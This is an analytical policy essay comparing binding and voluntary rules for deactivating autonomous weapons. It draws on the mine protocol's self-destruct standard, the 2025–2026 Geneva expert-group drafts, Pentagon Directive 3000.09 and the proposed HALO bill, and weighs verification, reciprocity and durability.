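The anti-personnel mine standard can be checked because it specifies a number, a deadline and a physical device. A tester can activate a batch of mines, wait 30 days and count how many have not destroyed themselves. The test does not require judging whether the mines behaved appropriately or seeing the manufacturer's designs.

The amended protocol also requires forces that scatter mines to record the number and type, the date and time of laying, and the self-destruct periods. New mines must be marked with their country of origin, production date and a serial or lot number. Clearance workers can use this information to compare the number of mines they find with the number laid and to trace a bad batch. An equivalent rule for drones would require a record of how many were launched and which software version each one ran.

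The protocol has no inspectors, so even rules that can be checked may go unchecked. States submit annual reports, which may cover the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and they consult one another about problems.

Targeting software is much harder to describe in this way. Suppose a treaty allowed it to mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. The software could identify 3,000 vehicles correctly in tests in dry summer weather and still misidentify one in 20 in snow. The treaty would have to specify the vehicles, the weather and the camera angle, and an enemy could still use untested camouflage. A mine's timer may run a little slower in the cold, but it doesn't have to identify anything to work.

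| | Scattered anti-personnel mine | Targeting software | Stop function of an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | At most 10% fail to self-destruct; at most 1 in 1,000 still function | Error rate varies with surroundings and enemy tactics | Share of stops that fail |
| Deadline | 30 and 120 days | None that fits every error | Seconds after a command, or minutes after a search period ends |
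| Device | Self-destruct mechanism and battery | No single part to inspect | Separate circuit that blocks the trigger |
| Change after inspection | Slow, mainly through ageing | Possible with every update | Limited if the circuit is independent of the software |

States have not agreed on what predictability, traceability and explainability mean. At the Geneva talks, Russia objected that nobody had defined these terms or shown how they would apply in practice. Pakistan replied that people need to anticipate what a system will do before they can judge its use lawful, and that investigators need to trace and explain what it did before they can hold anyone responsible. These are good reasons to want the three qualities, but a tester could not use them to decide whether a system has enough of each.

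Secrecy also makes inspection harder. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the Geneva report should require states to share source code or training data. Without them, an inspector can still count unexploded mines but would struggle to find out why a neural network confused a van with an armoured vehicle.

The mine standard is a better model for stopping an autonomous weapon than for judging its choice of targets. For example, a rule could allow no more than one munition in 1,000 to remain able to attack five minutes after its authorised search period ends, and could require a cut-off circuit that the targeting software cannot override. Testers could check this by timing munitions fitted with dummy warheads. The rule would not prevent a munition from striking a van by mistake in the first minute of its search.

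The ICRC's proposal borrows its wording on self-destruction and backup self-deactivation almost word for word from the mine protocol's clause on scattered anti-vehicle mines. The proposal is stricter in one respect, because it makes these mechanisms compulsory wherever a person cannot intervene. But like the anti-vehicle clause, it contains no failure rate or number of days, while the protocol's clause on anti-personnel mines includes both.

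## Voluntary guidelines compared with a new treaty or statute

Of six texts that deal with stopping an AI weapon, only the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is binding today, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Two drafts from other bodies are more detailed than the voluntary guidelines. One is the *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva. The other is the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO bill, which would turn much of the directive into a statute.

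### One duty in six texts

| Text | Whom it binds | Wording on stopping a system | Exceptions | Who checks | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principle, 2020 | Nobody legally | The department "will design and engineer" the ability to disengage or deactivate | None listed | The department itself | Criticism |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nobody legally | States "should" have safeguards, with deactivation as an example | None listed | Each state | Criticism from other endorsers |
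| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | US forces | Requires clear procedures to deactivate "system functions" | Mines and hand-guided munitions, among others | Testers, and senior officials for some weapons | Discipline, or refusal to field the weapon |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Nobody | States "should ensure" timely deactivation "and/or" a self-acting mechanism | Left for later talks | Nobody | None |
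| Geneva elements, September 2026 | Nobody | Deactivation was in the draft in the final week | Weapons that attack only a specific group people have chosen | Nobody | None |
| HALO bill, June 2026 | US Defense Department, if the bill becomes law | Weapons "shall" have procedures to "terminate, and disable all" functions | Some missile defences, mines and unarmed platforms, among others | Testers, senior officials and Congress | The department must stop using the weapon |

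The September elements contain "must" in several paragraphs, but this does not make them binding. They are part of an expert group's report and create no new duties. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate stated before joining the consensus that Türkiye understood each "must" as a reference to duties that a state already has.

### Timely deactivation in the Geneva draft

Expert meetings on these weapons began in 2014, and the parties to the CCW set up the current group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties asked the group for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This phrase allowed governments that oppose a treaty to help draft rules that could later become one. The group then met formally for 30 days over three years, working mainly on a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert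 in den Bosch.

Under the December draft, states should ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner" "and/or" have a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A munition with a radio but no timer would comply, although jamming could make it impossible to stop. One with a timer but no radio would also comply, but nobody could call it off after a ceasefire. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would cover both cases but also rule out cheap munitions without a data link.

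Even so, the Geneva draft is firmer than the Political Declaration, which mentions deactivation only as one example of a response to failure. A munition with neither a command link nor a self-acting mechanism would clearly fall short of the draft's wording. But the draft does not define "timely", and a drone that fires every 20 seconds needs a much shorter deadline than one that circles for an hour before it attacks.

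The draft also covers most other parts of safe deployment. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, train operators and the chain of command, and take measures against automation bias. The draft provides for understandable interfaces, but its main omission is fault detection, meaning a monitor that warns the operator when the weapon malfunctions.

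### What survived the final week of talks

The group adopted its final elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, after several changes in the last days. The chair deleted a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He suggested that the paragraph could return in future negotiations. If states were openly negotiating a treaty, they could use "shall".

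The training measures became slightly weaker. Under the December draft, states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, partly through training. The chair changed this to ensuring that these "can be understood", because understanding is hard to guarantee. He used the same phrase when he presented the adopted report a week later. A ministry could meet the new wording by providing a good manual, but the old wording gave examiners a reason to test whether operators had understood it.

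The deactivation measure was still in the draft during the final week, when Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" a weapon. On the last evening, Türkiye still referred to the measure on mission parameters, which came just before deactivation in the December draft. But Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The chair's summary, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions measures for exercising control but does not list them. It is unclear from these accounts whether the adopted text still includes deactivation.

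Negotiators also changed the phrase "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because it thought the text made clear that people exercise the control. The dispute resembles the one over "human or automated" shutdown at the Defense Innovation Board in 2019. In both cases, moving or removing the word "human" made it easier to argue that an automatic mechanism is enough.

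The final definition also complicates shutdown because it describes an autonomous weapon as a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that the sensor, the software and the weapon in such a combination may change with circumstances. If one drone finds a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and a second drone attacks, the network may send a third drone when the second is switched off. A duty to deactivate "the system" would therefore have to specify which part must stop.

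A commentary published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, argues that the final report does little more than restate existing IHL. This fairly describes the report's legal effect, but the draft measures were more specific than general IHL, which does not mention a limit on the number of engagements or a self-destruct mechanism. A later treaty could make such measures binding without restarting the drafting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly judged that the report, though it understated the group's progress, was enough to begin negotiations.

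### The November Review Conference

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty mandate. Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the Review Conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

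Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for states to negotiate a treaty within a year. The talks ended on 21 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, the conference adopted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do this. The legal news service JURIST reported that states will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted.

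Accounts differ on who blocked the stronger mandate. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia, while JURIST and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also name the United States. The difference matters little for the next two years because either government could block a binding text.

The United States favours voluntary norms. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued in earlier talks that human control is a new term, not a requirement of IHL, and that states understand it in different ways. It wanted the group to spell out existing law and specific measures that help implement it. This is a reasonable objection to a vague treaty but a weak one to a rule on shutdown, because "fires no more than five minutes after its search period ends" leaves less room for interpretation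 than "human control" does.

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that international humanitarian law already applies fully and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. It also opposes moving the talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where it has a veto. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

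Austria replied to this kind of caution that another mandate limited to discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both want binding rules that go beyond the September elements. For example, the ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres also urged the conference to move towards a binding instrument.

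Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". It is a step, because states have now agreed to write an instrument rather than only elements of one. But the decision most likely to divide them comes last, and by the end of 2028 they will have discussed these weapons for more than 14 years.

### The HALO bill

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the HALO bill on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services. It is not law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. A sponsor would then have to introduce it again.

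Much of the bill's wording follows Directive 3000.09, but several provisions are stricter.

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | HALO bill |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon that cannot stay within its limits | Must end the engagement or get operator input before continuing | Must end the engagement until an operator and a commander have evaluated it |
| Procedures for switching off | Cover "system functions" | Cover "all weapon system functions" |
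| Lost communications | No separate rule since 2023 | Uncrewed weapons may not attack targets nobody has selected |
| Review of training | Periodic | Every three months |
| Urgent military need | Deputy secretary can waive the senior review | No waiver |
| Supervised base defence in a populated area | Exempt from senior review | Needs senior review |

The termination clause would prevent an operator from pressing "continue" after a weapon has failed to stay within its limits. People would have to assess what went wrong and recommend changes before the weapon could prepare to attack again. This suits a gun or a reusable drone, but a loitering munition would probably run out of fuel during the assessment, so the pause would usually be permanent.

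The bill also requires review by a "designated commander" before a weapon attacks a previously unauthorised target or materially expands its search area. It defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. This makes responsibility clear, but read literally, it could give the decision to a general far from the fighting who knows little about the situation there. The rule would be easier to follow if it named the lowest-ranking officer with the authority to approve the attack.

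The Pentagon's 2012 rule on lost communications covered only certain semi-autonomous weapons. The bill would extend it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Under the bill, a weapon that loses contact may not attack individual targets, specific groups, or general classes of target that an operator has not selected. This wording needs more work because it can be read two ways. The Army's hypothetical munition can search for armoured vehicles by itself for 20 minutes when jammed. On a strict reading, an operator must have selected the individual vehicle or its group, so the Army could not use this mode. On a looser reading, selecting the class "armoured vehicles" before launch would be enough, and the rule would make very little difference.

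The strict reading better matches the text of the bill, which defines a specific target group in a way that excludes a general class of targets. But a programme office under pressure would have reason to choose the looser reading. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that selecting a class does not count as selecting the targets within it.

The bill requires a review of training every three months and a description of it to Congress every six months. This would show lawmakers whether training exists, but the bill sets no pass mark or test of how quickly operators can stop a weapon. It permits, but does not require, testers to examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and reject a recommendation. Given how little time the Patriot crews had, there is a stronger case for requiring that test than for requiring some of the reports the bill makes compulsory.

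The design rules exempt some important systems, including certain defences that must react faster than a person can approve each shot, provided that death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. Patriot would probably not qualify, because the exception for missile defence covers only systems used exclusively against incoming munitions, while Patriot also engages aircraft, and its mistakes in 2003 killed three airmen. Another part of the same exception lists "unmanned aircraft systems". This presumably means defences against drones, but it can be read as exempting drones themselves.

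Decision-support software falls largely outside the bill's design rules, which exclude systems that are not weapons and systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets. A program that proposes 40 targets a day could therefore be exempt from the rules on termination, even if people approve each one in 20 seconds.

The bill's strongest provision concerns weapons already in service. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law, and the defense secretary would then have another 180 days to review those weapons. The department must "immediately cease all use" of any weapon that the secretary cannot certify. Yet the plan for fixing that weapon must include any justification for its "continued use". Department lawyers could argue that this allows the weapon to stay in service, although the order to cease use is much clearer.

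Congress would depend mainly on the department's own reports to enforce these rules. The bill sets no penalty for a false or careless certification, but lawmakers could question the secretary or withhold money for the weapon. The bill would also create a central record of failures and unintended behaviour, which would help Congress and testers learn whether stop functions work outside a test range.

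### Speed and revision

Voluntary commitments can take effect quickly. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in American short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. Negotiating a treaty would have taken much longer. The Pentagon adopted its AI principles less than four months after the Defense Innovation Board proposed them.

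But some weapons treaties have taken less than two years to negotiate. Governments negotiated the ban on anti-personnel mines in about a year, from October 1996 to September 1997, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 15 months. Both times, they worked outside the CCW, which requires consensus. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions (Perrin 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*). The vote does not show how many states would join a treaty, because voting for a resolution is much easier than accepting limits on one's own weapons.

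The CCW's parties can also restrict a weapon before it comes into wide use, as they did in 1995 when they adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because armies already use some of them and value what they can do, whereas few states considered blinding lasers essential.

A treaty that required a weapon to stop within a set time would not go out of date as software changed, though one that named a particular kind of neural network would. Supporters of guidelines argue that treaties cannot keep up with software, but states can put technical details in an annex that is easier to change. In 2019, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok nerve agents to its lists, about 20 months after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury. Guidelines are easy to revise, but they don't necessarily improve. NATO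 updated its AI strategy in 2024 without rewording its principle on governability.

Guidelines do have an advantage in scope. The Political Declaration and the REAIM texts cover decision-support software as well as weapons, while a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave targeting software to guidelines and general IHL. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussions on military AI.

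### Participation by major powers

Supporters of voluntary texts usually argue that powerful states will join an agreement that does not bind them. By the end of 2024, almost 60 states had endorsed the Political Declaration, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but China and Russia had not. The United States and China endorsed the first REAIM text in 2023, but China did not endorse the next one in 2024. Neither country signed the 2026 text, according to *Fears of Helping the Enemy Are Blocking International Agreements on AI* (Tsagas, 2026). About a third of the governments at that year's summit endorsed it.

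These refusals weaken the argument that voluntary texts attract major powers. The 2026 text was also the most specific on training, which suggests that some governments object to detail even when it is not binding. The refusals may also reflect the change of American government since 2024, or a dislike of the summit's organisers or its other topics.

The September elements in Geneva drew much wider support, since the United States, Russia and China all joined the consensus. But each could remove wording it disliked, so a text that every major power accepts may add little to what those powers already do.

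A treaty without the major military powers would leave out the countries whose weapons matter most. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, but it still influenced American policy for a time. In 2014 the United States adopted a policy close to the treaty's rules everywhere except the Korean peninsula. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have a similar effect, particularly if allies refused to buy weapons that could not be stopped. But most of its early parties would probably be countries that were already cautious.

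### Verification

Opponents of binding rules point out that outsiders cannot inspect software well enough to detect violations. The history of biological weapons supports their argument. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A state that obeys a treaty without effective inspection may give up a weapon that its enemy keeps.

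Voluntary commitments do not make software easier to check. Bush and Gorbachev's voluntary nuclear cuts had no inspectors, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to carry out all its promises. Without inspections, neither side could prove its case to the public. The difficulty of checking software is therefore a reason to choose rules that people can check, whether or not they are binding.

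Inspections can have a large effect when a treaty covers things that inspectors can readily check. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave an international organisation the power to inspect declared stocks and factories, and by 2023 its parties had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. Syria's use of chemical weapons after it had declared its stocks showed that a declaration can be incomplete. A state could similarly show inspectors a drone with a working cut-off circuit and then send a version without one to war.

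Domestic law makes some checks easier. A congressional committee can examine classified test results that the United States would not show a foreign inspector, and the HALO bill would give it regular reports. The committee could learn that a stop command failed in two of 300 trials without publishing how the command works. But American lawmakers cannot inspect Russian drones, so a statute provides no assurance about an enemy's weapons.

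### Reciprocity

The strongest military objection to the HALO bill is that American drones might have to stop when jammed while enemy drones keep searching. Tsagas compares the wider contest over military AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both showed restraint, but each fears that the other will not. On this view, a country should bind itself only when its rivals do.

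Recent withdrawals from the mine ban treaty support that concern. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave. They border Russia, which never joined the treaty and was using mines in Ukraine. Their governments concluded that the treaty would restrict only their side in a possible war with Russia.

The objection applies less to off switches than to most weapons rules, because a state benefits from being able to stop its own malfunctioning weapon whatever its enemy does. The Patriot batteries in 2003 and the Gettysburg in 2024 hit their own side's aircraft. A rule that crews must be able to block further shots would have protected Americans and their allies even if no other country adopted it. Training and tests for forged commands also benefit a state that adopts them alone.

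A rule on lost communications puts a country at a greater disadvantage, because a jammed munition that may attack only what an operator has selected will miss some targets that an unrestricted enemy munition would hit. The bill reduces this disadvantage by allowing the munition to finish an attack on a selected target, which is how most AI-guided drones in Ukraine already work. The disadvantage would be much greater against an enemy who jams a whole region before an operator can select anything. A country could reasonably adopt the off-switch rule alone and wait for others before accepting a strict rule on lost communications.

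Treaties can also let states make their restraint conditional on their enemies' restraint. When states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons, many reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy used them first. Poison gas was largely absent from European battlefields in the Second World War, although fear of retaliation and the limited military value of gas may explain this better than the law. A similar reservation for autonomous weapons would be hard to apply, because a commander can recognise a gas attack but may be unable to tell whether an enemy drone's software or a human operator chose the target.

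### Changes of government

A new government can abandon a voluntary commitment without anyone else's approval. For example, President Obama restricted American use of anti-personnel mines to Korea in 2014, the Trump administration lifted that restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. A manufacturer that started redesigning its products in 2014 would have faced two reversals in eight years.

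A statute is harder to undo than voluntary guidelines, because repealing it takes both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. The HALO bill would also require weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's AI principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so that wording would remain the legal standard even if a later defense secretary rewrote the principles. The bill would give legal force to the principles' vague promise to be able to "disengage or deactivate" a weapon, and would order officials to turn it into testable requirements.

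States can leave treaties too, but usually only after a notice period. A party to the mine ban must give six months' notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when that period ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The CCW has a similar rule with one year's notice. A new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore be difficult to abandon during a war, when states would be most tempted to remove an off switch. For the same reason, a government that expects to fight soon may be reluctant to join.

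A voluntary commitment can also prepare the way for a binding one. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before states opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, by a researcher at SIPRI, argues that policymakers are weighing more options than a treaty or no treaty. The United States could, for instance, publish a maximum failure rate for its stop functions now and propose the same figure in Geneva by 2028. Other governments would then have a specific standard to accept or improve, and American forces would benefit from it even if the talks failed again.
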